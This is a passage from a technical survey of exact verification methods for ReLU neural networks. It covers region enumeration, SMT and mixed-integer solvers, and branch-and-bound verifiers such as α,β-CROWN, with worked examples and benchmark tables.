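LayerCert was faster than GeoCert on all 12 networks. It solved more programs than GeoCert on the network with three layers of 50 neurons, but timeouts could explain this apparent conflict with the theorem. Every method ran out of time on at least one image there, and a slower method solves fewer programs before the limit. The average times for this network are also too low, because each timeout counts as 30 minutes.

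The number of programs GeoCert solved did not grow steadily with depth. It solved 3,298 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons and 82 for one with five such layers. Only one network of each shape was tested, and the search ends as soon as it reaches a change of class, so a deeper network that happens to be less robust can take less time. The experiments are therefore a good comparison of the algorithms, but they don't show the effect of depth on its own.

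### Searching without an order of distance

A verifier that only has to decide whether a given ball is safe can visit the regions in any order. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) start from the region containing the given input and flip one neuron at a time. A linear program checks whether each new pattern fits any input in the ball, and the search continues until it has found all the regions. Like LayerCert, the method works layer by layer. Before searching within a region, it identifies the neurons whose borders cross the part of the region inside the ball and flips only those.

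One experiment used 50 images to test a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, the search found misclassified inputs for 11 of the images, and the number of regions in the ball of allowed inputs varied greatly from image to image. At 0.05, many images had a misclassified input in the first region, while for some others the search visited more than 10,000 regions before finding one. The network and the size of the ball were the same for every image in each test, so the differences between images come from where they lie relative to the neurons' borders and the class borders.

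Similar differences appeared for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For two of the three properties checked, visiting the first region was enough to identify every network that violated the property. For the third, it took about 10,000 regions to identify most of the violating networks.

Visiting every region also allows other checks, such as whether the output always rises with a given input and, if not, where it falls.

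### Enumerating millions of regions in parallel

The regions inside one first-layer region do not depend on those inside another. *Hyperlyve* uses this to divide the work among many processor cores without a shared list of visited regions. For each new region, it computes all the facets and corners together, instead of testing every neuron with a linear program. On a 64-core processor, it was much faster on larger networks than RPM and Relucent, two other programs that return the exact inequalities of every region:

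| Network | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 31,168 | 97 s | 72 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 78 s |
| Rejoin | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940 s |

Hyperlyve certifies the stability of control systems rather than the robustness of image classifiers. It trains a network to be a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system returns to its target. Hyperlyve checks these conditions in every region and uses a counterexample from each region that violates them for further training. For an early candidate function for the Lorenz system, Hyperlyve and two leading general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each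 found a first counterexample in about 2 seconds. The general verifiers stop at the first counterexample, but Hyperlyve found all 221 violating regions in 12 seconds.

Hyperlyve also proved stability for epidemic models with seven to ten inputs in just over 3 seconds each, while neither of the other verifiers finished within an hour. These Lyapunov networks had only three layers of eight neurons, and networks of this kind had fewer than 200 regions. The controlled systems have nonlinear equations, so a general verifier must bound the equations and the network together. Inside a single region, the network is affine, so only the equations need bounds. Image classifiers have no such equations, so this comparison does not show that enumeration would also be faster for them.

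Some properties depend on only a few of the regions. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, verify networks whose zero level encloses the states that a system can safely reach. They need to check only the regions that this level passes through, so they find one such region with interval bounds and then cross only into neighbours that also contain part of the level.

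Even fast enumeration becomes impractical for a ball around an image when many neurons are unstable. Hyperlyve enumerated the Rejoin network at about 6,800 regions per second. At that rate, the 2²⁰ patterns that 20 unstable first-layer neurons can produce around an MNIST image would take less than three minutes, but the 2⁴⁰ patterns from 40 such neurons would take about five years. Enumeration would take even longer in practice, because the time needed to compute a region's corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

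## Experiments with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Enumeration works with complete activation patterns, so 40 unstable neurons can already be too many. General-purpose solvers fix neuron states one at a time and often reach an answer after fixing only a few. Researchers have adapted both SMT and mixed-integer solvers to verification. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches over yes/no choices and checks whether they fit a set of linear inequalities. Serra and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver to count regions.

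### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. If a value is outside its limits, the method changes that value and adjusts others so that all the equations still hold. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for its pre-activation and h for its output, and at first allows values that violate h = max(0, z).

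Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1. They ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = h₁ + h₂, it also sets h₁ to 0.5.
2. Now h₁ is 0.5 but z₁ is still 0, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex repairs this by setting z₁ to 0.5.
3. Because z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, it sets x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5. The output h₂ = 0 is already correct for this z₂, so x = 0.5 answers the question.

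Reluplex starts its search without fixing any neuron as active or inactive. It splits a ReLU into these two cases only after repairing a mismatch between its input and output five times, and it tightens the variables' bounds as it goes. On the ACAS Xu networks, the tighter bounds often determined the states of all the remaining ReLUs after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs.

In a first test on two of these networks, Katz and colleagues ran solvers on eight simple queries about whether an output could reach a given value. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. With a limit of four hours, two general SMT solvers solved two queries each and two others solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three, each within a second, and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split the problem into cases.

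They then checked ten safety properties. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on four. On average, a proof took 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits, and its deepest branch split on 47 of the 300 neurons. Another property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested, in an average of five minutes and 570 splits. All these networks have the same size, so the 30-fold difference in time must come mainly from the properties and the input regions they cover.

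For one network, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input on which the advisory was inconsistent with the original lookup table. Simulations had already indicated this discrepancy. Reluplex timed out on another property, which covered a large input region.

### Planet and Marabou

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, a verifier that uses a SAT solver to choose neuron states. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program, with each undecided ReLU relaxed to a triangle, to check whether the partial pattern is still possible. If it is not, Planet records the conflicting states so that it does not try them together again. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), this relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but Planet has no heuristic for choosing which neurons to split on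 first.

Ehlers also tested how much the relaxation helps other solvers, using 500 questions about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Without the triangle inequalities, both Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow for practical use. With them, Gurobi was faster than Planet in most cases. Gurobi's timeouts on ACAS Xu may therefore have been due more to the constraints used than to its search method.

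Another of Ehlers's experiments shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on the question, even with the same network and allowed inputs. He used Planet to search for an image for which an MNIST network scores "2" higher than every other digit by at least a given margin.

| Required margin | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | image found | 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | image found | 32 min 35 s |
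| 35 | no answer | 4 hours (limit) |
| 50 | no such image exists | 4 min 41 s |

The largest margin this network can reach lies between 30 and 50, and the questions closest to that limit were probably the hardest. Solving time also jumped for robustness questions. Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing pixels by up to 8% could not turn one "3" into a "4", but at 12% it had no answer after four hours.

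Marabou, which Shmuel and Katz extended with multi-neuron relaxations, began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how a procedure called DeepSoI has since replaced Reluplex's one-by-one repairs. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce this total within the relaxation. If the total reaches zero, the solver has found an actual input with the required output. Otherwise it splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also recomputes DeepPoly bounds after every split.

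Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 problems from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Many parts of the program changed between the versions, so this comparison does not measure the effect of DeepSoI alone. Marabou can also compute bounds and then pass the problem to Gurobi, because each solver is faster on some problems.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

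In a mixed-integer program, each unstable neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If its pre-activation z lies between L and U, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Ua and h ≤ z − L(1 − a).

This is the encoding from the region counts, with the neuron's own bounds L and U replacing the large constant M. If a = 0, then h ≤ Ua forces the output to 0, and the last inequality still holds because z ≥ L. If a = 1, the second and last inequalities give h = z.

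Neuron 2 of the three-neuron example has z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, L = −3 and U = 1, so its inequalities are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ a and h ≤ z + 3(1 − a).

The solver starts with a relaxation in which a can take any value between 0 and 1. For a given z, the largest possible output occurs where the two upper limits on h are equal, at a = (z − L)/(U − L). This output is U(z − L)/(U − L), which is the upper line of the triangle. The solver's first bound on the margin is therefore −0.1, the same as the bound from the triangle linear program. It comes from the input (−1, 1), where a is ½. The solver then splits on a. The margin is at least 0.4 with a = 0 and at least 1.5 with a = 1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after three linear programs.

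The encoding stays exact if L and U are too wide, but the relaxation gets worse:

| Limits for neuron 2 | Largest output allowed at z = −1 | First bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| −10 and 10 | 4.5 | −4.1 |
| −3 and 3 | 1 | −0.6 |
| −3 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

In this example, one split is enough with any of these limits. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a bound that starts lower usually takes many more splits to become positive.

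### Tightening the limits first

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, a verifier that does most of its work computing these limits. In the paper's experiments, the tightest limits came from solving up to two linear programs per neuron. To avoid solving most of these programs, MIPVerify first computes interval bounds, then solves linear programs only for neurons that those bounds don't prove stable. It also drops any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

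They removed one step at a time to measure what each contributes. The test network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for tight linear bounds, with ε = 0.1. The table gives averages per image.

| Version | Time to find limits | Time to solve | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
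| Limits valid for all images, not just the ball | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 |
| Same constant M for both limits of a neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

The third version also needed a one-time initial computation of about an hour. Using one constant M, as several earlier mixed-integer verifiers had done, made verification about 1,300 times slower. The full method spent nearly all its time finding the limits and needed no search for over 95% of the images.

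MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a small MNIST network choose a given wrong class. This comparison is approximate, because Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues' experiments. Part of the difference may come from MIPVerify's solver, Gurobi. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced it with GLPK, the open-source solver on which Reluplex is based, the average time per image on the network with 4,804 ReLUs rose from 3.5 to 36 seconds, and verification timed out on almost 4% of the images.

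### What the solving time depended on

The same experiments covered networks with 400 to 107,496 ReLUs and set a time limit of 20 minutes per image. The MNIST networks in this table were tested at ε = 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 | On adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
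| MNIST, 1 layer of 500 | For tight semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | For tight linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | On adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | For tight linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | For tight linear bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same architecture, but the one trained on adversarial examples had 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long to verify. The network that took the longest to verify had only 500 neurons.

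The number of unstable neurons does not fully explain verification time either. The residual network, which has connections that skip layers, had the most unstable neurons but took only 15 seconds per image. For this network, MIPVerify could rule out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong classes from the limits alone, compared with none for the network with 500 neurons. The residual network also misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images.

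These averages depend heavily on a few difficult images. For the convolutional network trained on adversarial examples, at least half of the images needed no search, while about 1% needed more than 20,000 search nodes.

Tjeng and colleagues also changed the weights of the 500-neuron network but kept its depth, width and input dimension the same. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its output layer to zero, and rescaled the rest. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

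### Stronger encodings and their cost

The triangle relaxation depends on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum z, so it allows neuron 2 an output of 0.5 at (−1, 1), where the true output is 0. The tightest convex relaxation in terms of x₁ and x₂ is exact at that point, because (−1, 1) is a corner of the box and cannot be an average of other points in the box.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, derived the inequalities for this tighter relaxation. If a lies between 0 and 1, we can treat the input x as a mixture p + q, where p is a times an input that makes the neuron active and q is 1 − a times an input that makes it inactive. The neuron's output is then w·p + ba, where w contains its weights and b is its bias. There are two upper limits on each term wᵢpᵢ:

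- a times the largest value of wᵢxᵢ on the box;
- wᵢxᵢ minus 1 − a times the smallest value of wᵢxᵢ on the box.

Choosing one of these limits for each input gives 2ᵈ inequalities for a neuron with d inputs. For neuron 2, two of the four are already in the standard encoding, and the new ones are

h ≤ x₁ + 1 − a and h ≤ x₂ + 1 − a.

At (−1, 1), the first of these inequalities becomes h ≤ −a, so both a and h must be 0. With the new inequalities, the relaxation's lowest margin is 0.1, at the input (0, 0), and the solver proves robustness without splitting. The new relaxation can be tighter than the limit Salman and colleagues proved for single-neuron relaxations, because their theorem covers only relaxations of the ReLU as a function of z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter inequalities for single neurons in a fast bounding algorithm that outperformed the best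 possible triangle-based method.

The standard triangle relaxation can get much looser as the previous layer gets wider. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds up d inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half of them are 1 and half are −1, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to d/2, which is 50 for 100 inputs.

A solver cannot list 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities for a neuron that reads an MNIST image. Anderson and colleagues therefore start with the standard encoding and add inequalities only when the current solution violates them. To find the most violated one, the program only has to pick the smaller of the two limits for each input. The alternative, including p as extra variables for every neuron, would increase the number of continuous variables from 884 to 42,584 for an MNIST network with two layers of 50 neurons.

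The comparison of encodings used two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 692 ReLUs. One was trained normally, and the other with an added penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Gurobi ran for up to 30 minutes on each of 100 robustness questions per network, at ε = 0.1. The times are geometric means.

| Encoding | Normal training | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,233 s | 435 s |
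| With extra variables | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Standard, with inequalities added when violated | 174 s | 9 s |

Training with the penalty raised the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73% and slightly improved accuracy. The added inequalities made solving 7 times faster for the normally trained network and 47 times faster for the one trained with the penalty. With the standard encoding, 79 queries about the normally trained network timed out, although it is small for an image classifier.

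### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Research on these solvers still often uses small networks. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to design better mixed-integer encodings, and one of its test problems is finding the nearest misclassified image. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the mixed-integer encoding of fully connected networks to study when earlier runs on related problems can help a solver. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks.

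Other verifiers use mixed-integer programs for some steps. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduces BaVerLy, which checks the balls around several images together. It solves mixed-integer programs to bound neurons in the early layers, check the whole batch in the later layers, and examine single balls that may not be robust.

Exact verification also shows how much is missed by faster methods. For small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best radius certified by fast bounds, measured as the largest change to any pixel, was less than half the true one. They also tested a standard gradient attack on convolutional networks trained for tight linear bounds, using a different network for each ε. Among the images that a network classified correctly but not robustly, the attack failed to find an adversarial example for 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at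 ε = 0.4.

Such results are reliable only if the solver's model matches the network as it actually runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes a network with a planted backdoor. MIPVerify did not detect the backdoor and wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97%.

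## Branch and bound over activation patterns, for proofs and for counterexamples

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound. Verifiers built for neural networks do too, but most replace the linear programs with linear bound propagation, which is faster, and use the network's structure to choose their splits. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

### The loop, and why it ends

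The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems, each a partial activation pattern. The list starts with only the whole ball, with no neuron fixed.

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over the inputs that fit its partial pattern.
2. If the bound is positive, or if no input fits the pattern, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the relaxation reaches its minimum. If the true margin there is 0 or less, stop, because this input is a counterexample.
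4. If it is not, choose an unstable neuron and add two subproblems to the list, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
5. Repeat until the list is empty. The network is then robust.

The two halves of a split together contain every input of the original subproblem, so when the list is empty, every input in the ball belongs to a subproblem with a positive bound.

The loop always ends. If U neurons are unstable on the ball, each split fixes one of them, so no branch of the search tree contains more than U splits, and the tree has at most 2ᵁ leaves. Once a subproblem has fixed all U neurons, the margin is an affine function on a polytope. A linear program then either shows that the polytope is empty or returns the exact minimum and an input that attains it. A positive minimum closes the subproblem in step 2, and any other minimum gives a counterexample in step 3, so the loop never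 needs to split a fully fixed subproblem.

This argument depends on the linear program at the end. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Fast and Complete*, 2020) proved that a search using only ordinary bound propagation can fail to reach an answer. Their example has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first neuron minus the second, which is always 0, and the task is to prove that it is never negative. In the impossible case where the first neuron is inactive and the second is active, bound propagation computes 0 − x, which can be as low as −1, and no neurons are left to split.

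They also proved that the search is complete if a linear program detects which fully split cases are empty. Their verifier therefore uses fast bounds almost everywhere and calls a linear program only when the search stalls, which they defined in their experiments as having 12,000 subproblems still open.

### The search tree of the three-neuron example

For the three-neuron network, the triangle relaxation gives a first lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, at the input (−1, 1). The true margin there is 0.4, so this input is not a counterexample and the verifier has to split on a neuron, say neuron 1.

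- If neuron 1 is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. The pre-activation of neuron 2 is then at most −1, so neuron 2 is inactive as well. The margin is 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.6, which is at least 0.4.
- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is still unstable, but its narrower limits of −1 and 1 already raise the bound to 0.4.

The verifier bounds two subproblems instead of checking all four nominal patterns. In the active half, it leaves the state of neuron 2 open, so one bound covers two linear regions. The saving is far greater in larger networks. With 40 unstable neurons, there are about 10¹² nominal patterns, but if every branch closes after ten splits, the tree has only 1,024 leaves.

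### One framework for earlier verifiers

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2017) showed that earlier exact verifiers were special cases of branch and bound. They differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it, and how they bound it. Reluplex, for example, splits on neurons it has repaired too often and bounds by dropping some of the constraints. Its repairs serve as step 3, because a successful series of repairs ends in a real counterexample.

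Seeing the verifiers this way made it possible to vary one choice at a time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the longer version of the work, tests a program that splits neurons without a heuristic and uses the same triangles as Planet, but recomputes every neuron's limits after each split. It solved many more of the 188 ACAS Xu problems than Planet. The best program tested, which split inputs instead of neurons, solved 98.4% of them within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Part of the advantage may come from the linear programming solver, since Planet and Reluplex used GLPK and the new programs used Gurobi.

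Recomputing bounds with linear programs is slow, however. It took about 2 seconds per subproblem even on these small networks, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, a single linear program took more than 2 seconds, so a one-hour time limit allowed fewer than 1,800.

### Optimised slopes and batches of subproblems

Xu et al. replaced these linear programs with backward linear propagation and used gradients to improve the slopes α of the lower lines. This method is now called α-CROWN. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any gradient step. The experiments used 100 gradient steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each subproblem.

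If every neuron's limits are fixed, the best slopes only match the bound of the triangle linear program. But α-CROWN can do better, because the slopes also affect the limits of neurons in later layers. In the earlier second-layer example, changing one slope from 0 to 0.25 showed that the neuron was stable. A linear program cannot adjust these limits while it runs, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

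Backward propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound hundreds of subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each change on three CIFAR-10 networks, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). They compared their verifier with BaBSR, a version of Bunel's branch and bound that computes its bounds with linear programs. The table gives average seconds per question, with a limit of one hour.

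| Questions | BaBSR | Batches only | Optimised slopes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Batching alone did not help, because bounds with unoptimised slopes were so loose that splitting barely improved them. Combining batching with optimised slopes made verification 4.5 to 44 times faster. On the easy questions, the new verifier needed more branches than BaBSR, an average of 2,589 instead of 585, but each branch took about 5 milliseconds instead of 0.9 seconds.

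The Deep network needed far fewer branches than the Wide one (1,439 against 53,481), but each branch took about eight times as long. This is probably partly because the backward pass is longer, and partly because small trees leave batches unfilled and spread the initial computation over fewer branches. Each question also had its own radius, so these figures do not isolate the effects of depth and width.

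### Carrying the splits in the bound

After a split, ordinary bound propagation uses neuron 1's fixed state but still minimises the margin over the whole box, including inputs for which neuron 1 has the opposite state. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and co-authors introduced in 2021, corrects this with Lagrange multipliers.

Take the half where neuron 1 is inactive, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. If neuron 2 keeps its old limits of −3 and 1, backward propagation gives

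m ≥ −0.15x₁ − 0.35x₂ + 0.1,

which falls to −0.4 at (1, 1). But (1, 1) does not belong to this half. For any β ≥ 0, the product β(x₁ + x₂) is at most 0 throughout the half, so adding it to the right-hand side leaves a valid lower bound:

m ≥ (β − 0.15)x₁ + (β − 0.35)x₂ + 0.1.

With β = 0.25, the minimum over the box rises to −0.1. The multiplier acts as a penalty that raises the function at inputs outside the half.

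In general, let sⱼ be 1 if the subproblem fixes neuron j as inactive and −1 if it fixes it as active. Then sⱼzⱼ ≤ 0 for every fixed neuron on the inputs that belong to the subproblem. For any multipliers βⱼ ≥ 0, the margin on these inputs is therefore at least

the minimum over the whole ball of m(x) + Σ βⱼsⱼzⱼ(x).

To include the extra sum, the backward pass adds βⱼsⱼ to the coefficient of zⱼ when it reaches the layer of neuron j, then continues as before. The result is still a linear function of the input, and the verifier can improve the slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps.

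The same method tightens the neurons' limits. In the inactive half, −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative, so the pre-activation of neuron 2 is at most (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂) − 1. With β = 1, this bound is −1, which proves that neuron 2 is inactive. The next table shows the best bound for each half when the verifier ignores the split's inequality, uses it only for the margin, or uses it for both the margin and the limits of neuron 2.

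| Half | Inequality ignored | Used for the margin | Also used for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Neuron 1 active | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

In the first column, the bounds for both halves are lower than the bound for the original problem. Splitting removes the triangle around neuron 1, but it also forces the neuron's slope to be 0 or 1, while the original bound used the better slope of 0.25.

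Multipliers can also show that a subproblem is empty. If neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active, the input must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which no input does. Giving both inequalities the same multiplier β adds β(x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = β to the bound. The bound therefore rises without limit as β grows, and a verifier can discard the case without solving a linear program.

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN combines these methods with cutting planes, extra inequalities that constrain several neurons jointly. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer solver with bounds computed by α-CROWN.

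### Clipping the box

*Clip-and-Verify*, the 2025 paper by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear inequalities to shrink the box of inputs itself. Suppose a subproblem contains only inputs with a·x ≤ b. For each coordinate i, this implies

aᵢxᵢ ≤ b − (the sum of the smallest values of aⱼxⱼ for all other coordinates j),

which may be a tighter limit on xᵢ than the box already gives. The calculation needs no linear program, so it also suits a GPU.

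In the three-neuron example, making neuron 2 active gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. Interval bounds on the smaller box show that neuron 1 is active.

The inequality can also come from the margin. With a slope of 0.25, the first linear bound was m ≥ 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1. The margin is positive wherever the right-hand side is positive, so only inputs with x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1 remain to be checked. These inputs all have x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, so clipping shrinks the box to those ranges. On the smaller box, the pre-activation of neuron 2 is at most 0, so the neuron is stable inactive and the margin is at least 0.4, which proves the network robust without any splits.

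It does not always help. Making neuron 1 inactive gives the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which removes half of the input points but leaves the box unchanged, because (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy it. With hundreds of input coordinates this will happen often, since one coordinate can usually keep its full range if the others compensate. *Clip-and-Verify* therefore also uses the inequalities directly to tighten the limits of individual neurons.

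### Splitting neurons or inputs

A verifier can also split the box by halving the range of one input. In the example, halving the range of x₁ is enough to prove that the margin is positive. If x₁ is at most 0, neuron 2 is inactive and the margin is at least 0.4. If x₁ is at least 0, the linear lower bound on the margin is about 0.27 with a suitable slope.

Input splits have some practical advantages over neuron splits. Both halves are always non-empty boxes, so the verifier has no impossible combinations to detect. A smaller box also tightens the limits in every layer, whereas a neuron split does not as easily tighten the limits in layers before that neuron.

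Splitting input ranges can produce too many boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs twice gives 1,024 boxes, which is manageable, but halving each pixel range of an MNIST image once gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. A verifier does not need to halve every range, but if the answer depends a little on hundreds of pixels, halving a few of their ranges barely changes the bound. By contrast, splitting on a neuron adds an inequality that involves many pixels at once.

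A tree of input splits also has no last level, because a verifier can always halve a box again. If the smallest margin is positive, the bounds eventually become positive as the boxes shrink. If that margin is exactly 0, the search may never end unless the verifier accepts a small tolerance.

Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues found little difference between a simple input-splitting program and a simple neuron-splitting one. Choosing the right input to split mattered more. Their best program estimated how much each possible split would improve the bound, instead of always halving the longest side. Of the tools Ladner and colleagues describe, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

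### Choosing the next neuron

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the tree. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) illustrates this with a network that computes −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. The verifier must determine whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. If it splits on the first neuron first, it can discard the half where that neuron is inactive, because x₁ is then at most 0, so the second neuron is also inactive and the output is 0. If it splits on the second neuron first, it can discard neither half, because both contain outputs below −0.5.

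Trying every possible split would take too long, so BaBSR estimates the effect of each one. Splitting a neuron removes the loss caused by its upper line and changes how much its bias contributes to the bound. BaBSR adds up these two changes for the less favourable half and ignores the effects on earlier layers, so a single backward pass gives the scores of all neurons.

For neuron 2 of the three-neuron example, the upper line is at 0.75 when the pre-activation is 0, and a split recovers this 0.75. In the inactive half, the bound loses the bias's contribution of 0.25, so the score is 0.5. Neuron 1 has a positive weight in the margin and no bias, so its score is 0. BaBSR therefore splits neuron 2.

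Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), uses these scores only to make a shortlist of neurons. It then computes bounds for the two halves of each neuron's split and chooses the neuron with the best bounds. FSB is the standard method in α,β-CROWN.

#### Using the point where the relaxation fails

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) looks at where the bound fails instead of estimating an average improvement. A linear lower bound on the margin reaches its minimum at a corner of the box, x*, determined by the signs of the bound's coefficients. The method runs the real network at x*. If the margin there is positive, the relaxation must be inaccurate at x*, and the method looks for the neurons responsible.

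A neuron's score is the size of its coefficient in the backward pass multiplied by the gap at x* between its upper line and its true output. In the three-neuron example, x* is (−1, 1). Neuron 2 has a coefficient of size 1 and a gap of 0.5 there, so its score is 0.5. Neuron 1 scores 0 because the bound uses its lower line.

A neuron with a wider range of pre-activations can have a smaller gap at x*. Suppose one neuron's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at x*, and another's ranges from −4 to 4 and is 0 at x*. The gap is 1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second, so the second is the better candidate despite its narrower range.

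Li and his co-authors tested the three heuristics inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the average number of branches, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | FSB | Gap at x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 6 (10.3 s) | 8 (7.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) |
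| MNIST convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 651 (8.4 s) | 996 (9.6 s) |

FSB had the smallest trees on every network, but its trial splits took so long that it was the slowest method on Deep. The averages depend on a few hard questions. On Deep, the median was one branch for BaBSR and none for the other two. On Wide, the new method had a slightly lower median than BaBSR, but a few very large trees raised its average.

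When the score also counted gaps below the true output, the average on Deep rose from 9 branches to 976, for questions that both versions solved. The verifier can reduce these gaps by changing the slopes, so splitting neurons to reduce them is wasteful. Changing the slopes doesn't reduce the gaps above, because the upper line depends only on the neuron's limits. Replacing the coefficients from the backward pass with the real network's gradient at x* raised the average even more, from 8 branches to more than 300,000. The gradient is zero for every neuron that is inactive at x*, even if its relaxation is the reason the proof failed.

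#### Looking two splits ahead

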